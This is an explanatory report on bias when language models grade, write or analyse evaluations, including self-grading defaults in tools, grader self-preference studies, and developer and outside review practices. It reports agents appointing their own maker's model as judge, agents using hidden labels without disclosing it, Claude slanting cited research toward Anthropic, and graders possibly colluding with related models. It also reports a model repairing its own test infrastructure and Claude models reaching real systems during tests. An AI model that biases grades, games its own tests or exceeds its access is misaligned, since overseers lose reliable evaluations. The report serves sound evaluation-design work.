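| Dropping disputed criteria | Lower average bias on one test | Several graders, fewer criteria | Loss of difficult but useful criteria |
| Both presentation orders | Reliable against position bias only | Twice the calls | Preference for an author |
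| Step-by-step reasoning | Inconsistent | Longer replies | Bias may increase |
| Changing activations | Early experiments | Access to the model's internals | Reverses many correct verdicts |
| Correction with human labels | Follows from sampling theory if the assumptions hold | Hundreds of labels for each subject model | Wide intervals, errors in the human labels |

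## Keeping the roles apart inside a study

A team can choose an unrelated grader and still end up with self-grading, because several evaluation tools use the model being tested as the grader if nobody fills in the grader setting. The team therefore has to enforce the separation in its code and files, where other people can check it.

### What happens when nobody sets a grader

Inspect is evaluation software from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to UK AISI's *Model Grading*, its standard scorers for open-ended answers look for a grader in this order:

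1. The model that the scorer's own code names.
2. The model that the user has assigned to the "grader" role for this run.
3. The model under evaluation.

If a team runs a ready-made test on model A and forgets to set the grader option, the software uses A as the grader. The run finishes normally and reports an accuracy and a standard error, so nobody could tell from the score that A graded itself.

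Self-grading is a bigger problem when a study compares models. UK AISI's *Using Models* explains that when a user tests several models in one command without setting the grader role, each model grades its own answers. A gap between two models' scores could then come from the quality of their answers, from each model favouring its own answers, or from one model grading more strictly, and the scores alone can't separate these causes.

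To prevent this, the author of the test can write `ModelRole("grader", required=True)` in the scorer so that Inspect raises an error if the role is empty. UK AISI advises teams that write their own scorers to look up the grader inside the scoring function. Role assignments become visible only when the run starts, so code that looks up the grader while building the test won't find it and may get the subject model instead, even though the user named a different grader.

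The package vitals brings Inspect's approach to the programming language R, including the default that a model grades its own answers when no grader is named. In the tidyverse introduction to vitals, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answers a set of coding questions and then grades its own answers. The guide repeats the test with GPT-4o, again without naming a grader, and compares the two sets of scores in a regression. The example is meant to teach the commands, and the difference between the models is not significant, but anyone who copies it will be comparing two self-graded models. The help page for the grading function, *Model-based scoring* (2025), lists the grader option as empty by default but doesn't mention that the model then grades itself.

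Promptfoo, another testing tool, picks its default grader based on the account keys it finds on the computer. Promptfoo's *LLM Rubric* lists the choices, and a user with only an Anthropic key gets a Claude grader. A team that tests a company's model and has an account only with that company therefore gets a grader from the same company by default. Promptfoo's *Model-graded metrics* warns that self-grading can also happen through `defaultTest.provider`, which sets the model under test but also makes it the grader if the user has set no other. The setting for a separate grader has a similar name, `defaultTest.options.provider`, and is easy to confuse with it. According to Promptfoo's *About the Grader*, a single setting, `redteam.provider`, controls both the model that writes simulated attacks on a chatbot and the model that grades the results.

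The R package evalthat excludes models from grading their own responses unless the user overrides this default. The rule covers only the model that wrote the response, so another model from the same family could still grade it.

### Who may do what

The table assigns each role in a study and limits what its holder can see.

| Role | Who may fill it | What they may see |
|---|---|---|
| Writing questions, answer key and rubric | People or an unrelated model | Source material, but no outputs from the final run |
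| Building the software | Any coding assistant, if a person names the grader and checks the code | Practice questions |
| Answering | The subject models | The questions and permitted tools |
| Grading | A competent unrelated model, or a panel of them | Question, unnamed output, key and rubric |
| Regrading a sample | People, or an unrelated model from a different developer than the main grader | The same material, without the first verdict |
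| Analysing | A script, a person or an unrelated model | Scores and transcripts under code names |
| Reporting | A person, with drafting help from an unrelated model | The analysis plan and finished results |

A small team may not have a different model for every role. One model unrelated to A and B can both write the questions and grade the answers, because it has no known reason to favour either. But if its answer key contains a mistake, it will probably repeat the mistake when grading, so people should do the regrading.

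The study then runs as follows.

1. Write the exact version of the model for each role in a configuration file, and mark the grader as required.

2. Divide the questions into a practice set and a final set. Rubrics often need changes once real outputs arrive, and the team can make those changes on the practice set. As a starting point, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests keeping 20% to 30% of the questions for the final run.

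3. Before any model answers the final set, fix the rubric, the grader's version, its prompt and settings, the rule for disagreements and the reasons for excluding a run. Save them with a date that the team can't change later, for example in a public preregistration.

4. Run each subject model in a fresh session with memory switched off. Keep the answer key and rubric where it can't reach them, and block internet access unless the task needs it. The International Network warns that models sometimes find solution files left in the test environment.

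5. Replace the models' names with random codes, remove names from the outputs themselves, and store the list of codes away from the grading files.

6. Start a new session for every grading request, so that earlier verdicts can't influence the next one.

7. Log the full prompt and reply for every grading call, with the model version, provider, settings and code version. Repeating the calls later is no substitute. Inspect's default prompts contain a new random code each time, so a second run may not reproduce the grades.

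8. Draw a random sample of outputs and have someone from the "regrading" row mark it.

9. Apply the rule for disagreements, finish sorting the errors, and only then match the codes to the models.

Inspect's prompts also use a random code to separate the subject model's answer from the grader's instructions. The answer reaches the grader as text, so it could contain a fake verdict or an instruction to award full marks. Inspect marks the beginning and end of each answer with the code and tells the grader to treat any marker without it as part of the answer. The subject model writes its answer before the code exists, so it can't forge the marker.

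### Hiding names and fixing the rules

Removing model names from a file is more reliable than telling a grader to ignore them. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked two coding agents to pick the best of four answers to each question in a file. Claude Haiku 4.5 had written every answer, but the file attributed the four at random to two Anthropic models and two OpenAI models. A fair grader would choose each label 25% of the time.

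Both agents favoured the labels of more capable models and, more weakly, those of their own company's models. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, chose the label "Claude 3 Opus" for 37% of mathematical proofs and "GPT-4o" for 26%. Codex, running GPT-5.4, preferred the GPT-4o label on everyday requests but not on proofs. The agents' ratings of the models' abilities did not fit the explanation that they simply believed one model was better. Neither agent mentioned using the labels in its messages to the user in any of its 250 runs on each set of questions.

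Betley and colleagues then told the agents to load only the columns suitable for a fair assessment. This removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. Both agents assessed fairly when the instruction named the two columns they could load. Deleting the label column is better still, because it works even if an agent ignores its instructions.

Another of their experiments shows why the rule for interpreting a result has to be set before the result is known. They asked models to choose at random between two leisure activities. Without tools, GPT-5.5's choices closely followed the preferences it had stated separately, with a correlation of 0.82. With a clock, whose digits could serve as a random number, the correlation fell only to 0.53, because the model often decided what the digits meant after reading them. With a coin-flip tool, which comes with an obvious rule, the correlation fell to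 0.14. Researchers can similarly let their preferences affect a result if they decide how to treat a split vote after seeing which model it helps.

In Inspect, a panel's grade counts only if more than half of the graders give it. If one of three graders returns an unreadable verdict, the output is scored only if the other two agree. Unscored outputs drop out of the average, so a team should report how many each subject model has.

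If different subject models have different graders, the researchers also need to correct for how strict each grader is. *VibeVideoBench* (2026), a test of agents that make videos, used three grading panels. As a check, it scored each agent only with panels from outside the agent's family, which left one panel for Google's agents, two for OpenAI's and all three for Anthropic's. One panel scored 0.27 points below the average of the three, and the others scored 0.13 and 0.14 points above it. Without a correction, the choice of panels alone raised the scores of Google's agents by 0.14 points and lowered those of OpenAI's by 0.07, which put an Anthropic agent ahead of an OpenAI one. After the correction, the researchers found that the ranking did not depend on self-preference.

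*Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026) combined many of these precautions in a study of how 60 models respond when a user keeps insisting on something wrong or unwise. Six graders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI labelled each conversation, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Parikh revised the labelling scheme once, froze it, and later preregistered predictions for six new scenarios. All three companies also had models in the study, so Parikh repeated the analysis, leaving out each company's graders in turn. Anthropic's models acknowledged the user's feelings most often. Which company developed a model explained 59% of the variation in this behaviour, and 57% when Anthropic's graders were left out.

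The roles were still not fully separate. Claude models helped run the labelling, build the analysis and draft the text, and Anthropic's models gave in least often on the new scenarios. Parikh discloses this help, but leaving out the Claude graders cannot test whether the help affected the analysis or the writing.

### Test items written by a model

A model that writes the test can gain an advantage before grading starts. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) measured this with translation in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of four languages that models know less well: Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. Each model then translated all the texts into English.

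In one version, an independent metric scored the translations, so any bias had to come from the texts. In another, the model that had written the texts also graded the translations. Separately, the models graded translations of texts written by people. The researchers ranked the three translations of each text, then compared each model's rank when it wrote the texts or did the grading with its average rank when the other two models did. The table shows how many places each model gained.

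| Model | Wrote the test only | Graded only | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

When the three models both wrote the test and graded the answers, each came first in its own ranking. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound, because doing both produced a larger bias than writing the test alone. But for Gemini and GPT-4.1, the bias from doing both was no larger than the bias from grading alone, so the evidence for compounding comes mainly from Claude's results.

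Like the family lifts, the first column overstates the effect, because a test that moves its author up must move the other models down. If each author's gain came equally from the other two models, the corrected figures would be about 0.06 for Gemini, 0.22 for GPT-4.1 and 0.02 for Claude.

Part of the advantage came from the texts each model wrote. When a model had to supply its own translation along with each text, it wrote texts that were easier for it to translate. The bias persisted when the models wrote only the texts, perhaps because each wrote in a distinctive way in languages it handled poorly. About 22% of Gemini's texts and 6% of GPT-4.1's contained heavy repetition, and models translated their own repetitive texts better than the other models did.

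The bias was much smaller, at most 0.15 places in either direction, when the models wrote in English for translation into Bemba or Aymara. In a separate test with chat questions, the bias in English and Korean was near zero for Gemini and Claude. GPT-4.1 gained 0.21 places in both languages, about as much as in Bemba, although Xu and colleagues describe the bias in English and Korean as near zero.

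Choosing more varied texts reduced the bias. The researchers compared the 50 texts most similar to a model's other texts with the 50 least similar. With the independent metric, the bias fell from 0.24 to 0.17 for Gemini, from 0.30 to 0.20 for GPT-4.1, and from 0.21 to slightly below zero for Claude. When the models also graded, the reduction for GPT-4.1 was not significant.

Other benchmarks have found that models have little advantage on items they wrote themselves. *MentalBench* (2026), a test of psychiatric diagnosis, had GPT, Gemini and Qwen models each write part of the data. GPT-5.1 scored 35.5% on GPT's items and 36.7% on Gemini's, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 42.2% on GPT's items and 43.7% on Gemini's. Both models did better on Gemini's items, which suggests that those items were easier. Gemini scored 1.5 points higher on them and GPT-5.1 scored 1.2 points higher, so only the 0.3-point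 difference could reflect an advantage on a model's own items.

Any team can make this comparison if two or more models write the questions. *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) did so on a larger scale, with several models writing tests and a panel of models answering them. How much a model favoured itself or its family depended on the test. Skill at writing tests was only moderately correlated with skill at answering them (0.37), so the model that answers best is not necessarily the best at writing tests.

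Protecting the answer key matters more than protecting the wording of the questions, because if the subject model writes the key, its mistakes become the correct answers. *SOMA* (2026), a test of video understanding, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write questions and also tested that model. To limit the risk, it had Gemini fill in fixed templates and used rules to derive the right and wrong options from existing annotations. Where a model has to write freely, the team should use one model family for writing and another for scoring, as *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) recommends for artificial résumés.

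### Coding assistants that choose the grader

Many teams ask a coding assistant to build the evaluation, and the assistant may then choose the grader. Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* began with a classroom project in which Claude Code assembled a "council" of models from five companies and always made Claude the chair. The researchers then ran three experiments on Claude Code (using Claude Opus 4.6) and Codex (using GPT-5.3).

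The experiment on graders used 30 scenarios, such as certifying an election or examining a patent, in which the agent had to appoint one or more models as judges. When Codex and Claude Code could choose any model, both almost always appointed their own. When the prompt recommended a competitor, Codex usually followed the recommendation, but Claude Code still appointed Claude 92% of the time.

The software around the model seems to matter more than the model. Without Claude Code's built-in instructions, the same Claude model appointed itself as judge only 7% of the time when the prompt recommended a competitor. In another experiment, agents had to add an AI feature to a program. When free to choose a programming library, Claude Code picked Anthropic's in over 80% of runs, while the model alone did so in 22%. In one run, Claude Code's reasoning referred to a built-in description of Anthropic's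 library. Free Systems has no such evidence for the choice of judges, so the cause there is less certain.

In the experiment on code review, both agents graded 25 pieces of Python code, which the researchers attributed at random to Claude, Codex, a human or nobody. Neither agent gave meaningfully higher grades to code that carried its own company's name. The code varied widely in quality, so the label may have influenced the grades less than in the experiment by Betley and colleagues, where one model had written all the answers. An agent can therefore show no meaningful bias in a grading test and still choose its maker's model as grader.

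This tendency also varies between models and tasks. In *DecisionBench* (2026), agents could hand parts of a task to other models. GPT-5.5 chose OpenAI models 3.65 times as often as chance would predict, though in only 52 cases. Anthropic's agents showed no preference for their own company's models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose Google's models less often than chance would predict. Chance is a crude baseline, since one company's models may suit the task better. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) compares each model with unaffiliated models on the same tasks, which is a better baseline.

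A person should choose the grader before the assistant writes any code. Once the code is written, someone should search it for model names and model developers' libraries, then do a short trial run and check the log to confirm which model did the grading.

### Analysts that know the names

An analyst can change a result without changing any grades. Suppose models A and B each fail 40 of 200 tasks. A model analyzing the failed transcripts attributes 10 of A's failures to technical faults, but only 2 of B's, and the team excludes those runs. A's success rate rises to 84.2% (160 of 190) and B's to 80.8% (160 of 198), a gap of 3.4 points between models that had the same success rate before the exclusions.

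The closest evidence that a model might do this comes from career advice. Betley and colleagues had users describe an interesting current job and a better-paid but duller offer, then ask for research on how much interesting work matters. One relevant paper argues that employees can reshape a dull job. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of answers when the offer came from Anthropic, and in 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. It also described the paper as more favourable to leaving the current job when the offer came from Anthropic. All the Claude models tested favoured Anthropic in this way, while OpenAI's models showed no bias and Google's models leaned slightly against Google.

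Deciding which failures to excuse involves similar choices about what to mention and how to describe it, but the experiment did not test this directly. The precaution takes little effort in any case. The analyst should work with code names, apply exclusion rules that the team wrote beforehand, and read successful transcripts as well as failed ones, because a technical fault can also produce an undeserved success.

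### The running example with the roles separated

In the original example, a model related to A graded A against B, and A drafted the paper. In the repaired version, people write 400 questions and a rubric, and test the rubric on a separate practice set. A and B answer in separate sessions. A competent grader from a third developer compares each pair of answers in both orders, without the models' names. The software requires the grader role to be set explicitly, so it cannot fall back to A or B. Two people regrade 100 random pairs without seeing the grader's verdicts. A script calculates the win rates with the models under code names, and a person writes the paper.

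If A and B are equally good, the old design's 5-point bias could easily make A look better. With an unbiased grader, A's expected win rate is 50%, with a 95% interval from 45.1% to 54.9%, so the team would correctly report no clear difference.

The regrading can expose a severe bias but may not rule out a smaller one. If the people disagree with the grader on 15 of the 100 pairs, the estimate of its leaning has a margin of error of about 7.6 points either way, which is too wide to rule out a bias of 5 points. An 80% chance of detecting a 5-point bias would require more than 450 regraded pairs, and the whole study has only 400. The team should decide in advance what to do if the sample looks bad, such as having people grade all the pairs.

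### Signs that the separation failed

A reader with access to the logs can check most of these points in an hour, and several are visible in the methods section alone.

- The paper names the evaluation software but not the grader, or gives the grader's name without a version.
- The log shows no model in the grader role, or the grading calls went to the subject model.
- The grader changes from one subject model to the next, with no correction for strictness.
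- A grading prompt contains a model's name, perhaps in a file name or a column heading.
- The rubric, grading prompt or exclusion rules have a later date than the first final outputs.
- The log contains several grading runs on the same outputs, but the paper reports only one and does not explain the choice.
- One subject model has many more unscored or excluded outputs than another.
- A subject model's transcript shows it opening the answer key, the rubric or another model's answers.
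- The paper reports a panel of three, but some outputs have only one or two recorded votes.
- The same model wrote the answer key and took the test.

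## Developers that grade their own models, and outside evaluators

Before an AI company releases a model, it has to decide whether the model is safe enough. Much of the evidence comes from test transcripts, which record what the model wrote and did. One release can produce hundreds of thousands of them, more than people can read, so Anthropic has its own Claude models read and score many of them. A developer with a biased grader may release a model with a dangerous fault that nobody has noticed, which is a more serious mistake than the wrong ranking a research team might publish.

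Anthropic describes its graders in its system cards, the documents it releases with each new model. This makes the company easy to criticise, but a developer that discloses less could have the same problems.

### Where Claude grades Claude

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the company ran every evaluation itself unless the card names an outside tester. Claude Opus 4.5, the new model's predecessor, graded a large automated audit of its behaviour. Opus 4.5 also judged how readily models from several developers would help a user produce fake science, so a Claude model was comparing Claude with its competitors. Opus 4.6 generated such content for only one of 90 prompts.

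People checked some of these grades. When Opus 4.5 scored how closely answers followed official government positions, researchers compared the answers by hand and found that the scores captured the general trend. This kind of check can catch a badly wrong grader, but it is too coarse to measure a small bias.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two releases of one underlying model, describes an audit in which a version of Claude Opus 4.8 both conducted and scored the investigations, about 1,450 per tested model. This version lacked the usual training to refuse harmful requests. If it doesn't recognise a kind of misconduct, it probably won't test for that misconduct or penalise it.

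Not every test in the cards relies on a model's judgement. In a test of attacks hidden in web pages, for example, a program checks whether the attack succeeded.

### Anthropic's test for self-preference

Anthropic uses Claude models to grade its behavioural audits. According to its *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), a grader might "intentionally or accidentally" collude with a model that it recognises as itself or a relative. Anthropic has therefore tested whether its models are more lenient when they believe that Claude wrote a transcript.

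The researchers had a small, weak model produce transcripts of an AI agent at work. In some of them, the agent did something unacceptable, such as giving itself extra permissions or misleading the user. The model under test then scored how safely the agent had behaved, from 0 to 10. The prompt attributed the transcript either to Claude or to another leading model, and the researchers took the difference between the average scores under the two labels. A positive difference means the grader was more lenient towards "Claude".

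They ran this in four variants, which differed in whether they reminded the grader that it was Claude and whether the grader reasoned before scoring.

The table combines the April results with those from three other cards, including Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8.

| Grader | Extra leniency towards "Claude" | Card |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 | Measurable, especially with the reminder | Opus 4.6, February |
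| Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 | Under 0.2 points | Opus 4.6, February |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Noticeable in three of the four variants, but less than in the weaker 4.5 models | Mythos Preview, April |
| Mythos Preview, an earlier version | Under 0.1 points, not significant | Mythos Preview, April |
| Opus 4.7 | Small but significant, up to 0.4 points in one variant | Opus 4.8, May |
| Opus 4.8 | None measurable in any variant | Opus 4.8, May |
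| Mythos 5 | No significant bias | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June |

Opus 4.7 showed more of the bias than Opus 4.6 did, so a good result for one model does not guarantee a good result for its successor. Opus 4.7 also gave higher scores to work labelled as its own in the story-element experiment described earlier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, lists no self-preference test among its sections.

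These results are encouraging about labels, but they provide little evidence about the bias that appears when a grader sees no label, because the design deliberately excludes it. Anthropic used transcripts from a "Haiku-class" model that was not among the graders, so no grader could recognise its own work. Each transcript also appeared under both labels. If a grader favours the familiar style of a related model, it does so equally under either label, and the subtraction removes the effect.

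The subtraction also hides problems that the grader overlooks under both labels. Suppose an agent misleads a user and the transcript deserves a 2, but the grader overlooks the deception and gives it a 7 whether the label reads "Claude" or "another model". The grader's measured self-preference is zero, even though both scores are 5 points too high.

An average difference of 0.2 points could be harmless or serious, depending on how it is spread. It might come from a 0.2-point bonus on every transcript, or from a 2-point bonus on one transcript in ten. If those were the transcripts with the worst behaviour, the grader could miss several serious failures while its average barely moved. The bias also matters more when the audit has to detect small differences between models. If two models' safety scores are half a point apart, a 0.2-point bias is 40% of the gap.

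Anthropic normally tests the final release of each model, but the grader in the 1,450-investigation audit was a variant of Opus 4.8 with different training. The variant's bias could differ from the release's, so Anthropic would need to test the variant separately.

A better test would use real transcripts from the grader's own model and from other developers' models, with the names removed. People would mark which transcripts contain misconduct, and the researchers would compare how often the grader misses it in each group. Pombal and colleagues made this kind of comparison on tasks where a program could check the answers. It would take more work here because people would have to read the transcripts.

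### Claude Opus 4.6 repairs its own tests

A model can affect its own results without grading its outputs. Anthropic discloses in the Opus 4.6 card that its staff used the model extensively to "debug its own evaluation infrastructure, analyze results, and fix issues under time pressure". The company warns that a model with harmful goals could use this access to influence the tests meant to detect those goals. It adds that teams on tight deadlines may accept code changes they do not fully understand.

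Anthropic thinks the risk was not significant because models trained by its current methods are unlikely to have such goals, and because it found no evidence of them in Opus 4.6. The second reason is partly circular, since that finding presumably relied in part on software that Opus 4.6 had helped to repair, though outside groups such as the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research also tested the model.

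The more ordinary risk is that the model repairs only the errors that lowered its score, which can happen without bad intentions. Suppose a model passes 70 of 100 tasks. Six of its failures come from broken test environments and six of its passes come from loopholes in the scoring, so the errors cancel and its true score is 70. But people usually look for bugs where a model has failed. If they ask the model to investigate its failures, it will repair the six broken environments and leave the loopholes alone. Every repair will be correct, but the score will rise to 76.

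The card's passage on debugging doesn't include the number of changes or describe any review of them. A developer could make this kind of help much easier to trust by listing every change made after the first scores and having someone inspect passes as well as failures. The developer should also rerun the previous model on the repaired software. If only the new model's score rises, someone should examine the repairs more closely.

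Anthropic also has Claude review its written conclusions. For the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, it gave Mythos Preview access to many internal discussions and a near-final draft of the alignment section, which assesses whether the model has harmful tendencies. Mythos Preview concluded that the draft was fair but noted some omissions, including the reasoning behind decisions that staff had expected to worsen some safety results. Anthropic found the review broadly reasonable but slightly warmer in tone than its list of concerns seemed to justify.

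Such a review isn't an independent opinion. Mythos Preview wrote about "my alignment properties", although the draft concerned a different model. And unless Anthropic told it to avoid earlier Claude reviews, it found them in the company's files and wrote something very similar. The review is still useful for finding omissions, since few outsiders could compare the draft with internal discussions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August, which assesses the danger from all the company's models together, lists another review by Claude in its contents.

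### Regrading political bias with GPT-5

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used a Claude model to compare Claude with four competitors, then checked the result with a competitor's model. Six models answered 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair took opposing political sides, such as essays for and against the same policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether each model helped both sides equally well. It also recorded whether the answers acknowledged opposing views and whether the model refused.

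Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The grader's own score was slightly below those of two competitors. This rules out a bias large enough to put it first, but a smaller bias could still have added a few points to its score.

Anthropic regraded a sample with Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5. The correlations below compare the scores that two graders gave the models.

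| Measure | Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Even-handedness | above 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Opposing views | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Refusals | 0.91 | 0.82 |

Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 about the even-handedness of individual pairs 92% of the time, and with Opus 4.1 94% of the time. Human graders agreed 85% of the time in a similar exercise. Anthropic concludes that the results did not depend strongly on the grader.

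The 92% agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The six models' average score was about 90%, and two graders that each approve 90% of pairs at random will agree on 82% of them. The observed agreement is only a little over halfway from 82% to 100%. If the correlations are based on one overall score for each of the six models, they are also very imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.86 would run from about 0.16 to 0.98.

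The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* gives more detail on GPT-5's grading of 250 prompts. Claude and GPT-5 differed most in their grades for Llama 4, which belongs to neither grader's family, so favouritism doesn't easily explain the gap. When Anthropic's staff read the disputed cases, they found the graders applying the instructions differently. Claude marked down pairs in which one answer was polite and neutral but never did what the user had asked, and pairs in which one answer was noticeably more persuasive. GPT-5 sometimes approved pairs of either kind.

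Claude's verdicts came from the probabilities it gave to each possible verdict, while GPT-5 stated its verdicts in words because its probabilities were unavailable. According to Anthropic's notes published with the code, the team lowered Claude's threshold for opposing views from 0.5 to 0.1 to match GPT-5 better. Some of the agreement on that measure therefore comes from the adjustment. The threshold for even-handedness stayed at 0.5.

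Opus 4.1 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 more closely than GPT-5 did on every measure. This could be because models from the same family grade similarly, or because the verdicts were recorded in different ways. Either way, the GPT-5 comparison is much more informative. Its most useful result was the disagreement over Llama 4, which revealed an ambiguity in the marking instructions.

### The estimate that Claude led 26% of the research

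In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. A rater has to decide who "led" a piece of work when a person sets the goal, Claude proposes a method, and the two revise it together. A Claude rater could easily give Claude too much credit.

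The rater's figure for February was less than 1%. If the rater had always credited Claude with 5% of the work that people led, that figure would have been at least 5%. So a constant error of this kind can't explain much of the rise, provided Anthropic used the same rater and definition throughout.

However, the error could have grown. Claude may have done enough to make it hard to judge who led in only a few projects in February, but in many by August. If Claude had really led 16% of the work and the rater wrongly credited it with 12% of the rest, the result would also be 26%. Anthropic could check this by taking a random sample of projects and asking the people who did the work who led it, without showing them the model's rating. Their answers would be biased too, since some people overstate their own part, but those biases would at least differ from Claude's.

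### The case for using the developer's own model

A developer's newest model may be the best grader that exists, and for a while only the developer has it. A weaker grader from another company could make more mistakes than a strong but biased one, as the small Gemma model did on HealthBench. Some transcripts also contain company secrets or dangerous technical details, which a developer has good reason not to send to a competitor.

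The number of transcripts is another practical reason to use a model as a grader. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected. To look for similar incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. At five minutes each, one person would need about 380 years of full-time work to read the flagged transcripts.

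The review found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar or worse severity. This is reassuring, but finding four out of four doesn't prove the method is reliable. A review with only a 50% chance of detecting each incident would still find all four one time in 16. The known incidents may also be the easiest to find, since earlier searches had uncovered them.

A developer can keep its transcripts confidential without using its own model as the grader, by running another company's open model on its own computers. The open model may be less capable and may have learned from the developer's outputs, so it would need the same checks as any other grader. Even if it isn't good enough to replace the main grader, it could give a second opinion on a sample of the transcripts.

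Anthropic's label test found a small bias, which is a good reason to worry less about a grader favouring a name, but not a reason to worry less about the shared mistakes that Goel and colleagues measured.

### Why agreement between relatives is weak evidence

Developers often use one of their models to check another's grading. The two graders can agree almost perfectly because both are right or because both miss the same errors, so agreement alone doesn't show that the grades are correct.

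Suppose 40 of 1,000 transcripts contain misconduct, and two graders each detect 20 of the 40 with no false alarms. If the graders are closely related models, they may detect the same 20, in which case they agree on all 1,000 transcripts and find 20 cases between them. If their mistakes are independent, they detect 10 of the same cases and each finds 10 that the other misses, so they agree on 98% of the transcripts but find 30 cases between them.

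The overlap also gives an estimate of the total number of cases, including those both graders missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They catch, mark and release some, then check how many fish in the next catch are marked. With independent graders, the estimate is 20 × 20 / 10 = 40 cases, which is correct. With the two related graders, it is 20 × 20 / 20 = 20, so the developer would conclude that it had found every case. Real graders fall between these extremes, and even unrelated ones share some mistakes, so the estimate is usually too low.

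A more direct check is to plant known cases. People outside the grading team write transcripts with varied kinds of misconduct and mix them into the real ones. If they plant 60 cases and the grader finds them all, it probably misses fewer than 5% of similar cases. The developer should not use a model from the grader's family to write the planted transcripts, because that model might leave out the same kinds of misconduct that the grader overlooks.

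### What METR saw and what it could publish

An outside evaluator can question the developer's whole argument as well as its grades. METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, has reviewed Anthropic's work several times in 2026, with varying access.

Anthropic gave METR (2026) an unredacted version of its report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, and METR reviewed both the first version, from February, and a revised one from March. METR was willing to disagree with the company that gave it access. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February risk report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research.

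Three more reviews followed in the autumn.

| Review | What METR saw | What Anthropic could do | What it removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment risk, 20 October | The internal version of the August risk report | Veto publication or redact any part | Nothing |
| Risk from automated research, 5 November | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | Redact non-public information | Some information, with the important redactions described in the review |
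| Research acceleration, 5 November | Extensive internal data | Redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and described their work as "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because its models' abilities were still limited. They put less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

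Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's report, so they could test its reasoning but could not regrade the transcripts behind it. If a Claude grader had missed some misconduct, the report would not have included it.

Anthropic could have vetoed the October review but did not, and its feedback changed none of the conclusions. That is to the company's credit, but the unused veto offers readers little reassurance, because they would never have seen a review that Anthropic had blocked.

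In November, METR had much more information. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

The companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. This supports the general picture behind Anthropic's 26% estimate, but the study measured the pace of progress, not who led the work.

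Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic said its redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a reasonable concern. But METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. METR did list the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

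More access for an evaluator doesn't always give the public more evidence. METR could publish everything it wrote in October. It saw much more in November, but could not share most of the evidence that had persuaded it. Its November conclusions are still better founded, because someone outside the company examined the internal data. Giving a second outside group the same data would help most, since readers could then compare two independent judgements without seeing the confidential data.

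Preparing for an outside review can uncover problems. Anthropic's first search for cybersecurity incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and that set contained a fourth incident. Staff noticed the omission only in August, while they were gathering material for METR.

### What makes an outside evaluator independent

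METR's terms differed between October and November, so readers cannot judge how independent a review was from the evaluator's name alone. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reported a further change in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team. It also provided them with company computers and office space, and it has no veto over the publication of their risk analysis.

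A reader can check an outside review against the following conditions:

- The developer can't block publication. If it can ask for changes, the evaluator says what changed. Jurkovic and colleagues did this even though Anthropic had a veto.
- The evaluator can report that a redaction took place and whether a conclusion depends on it. METR had this right in November.
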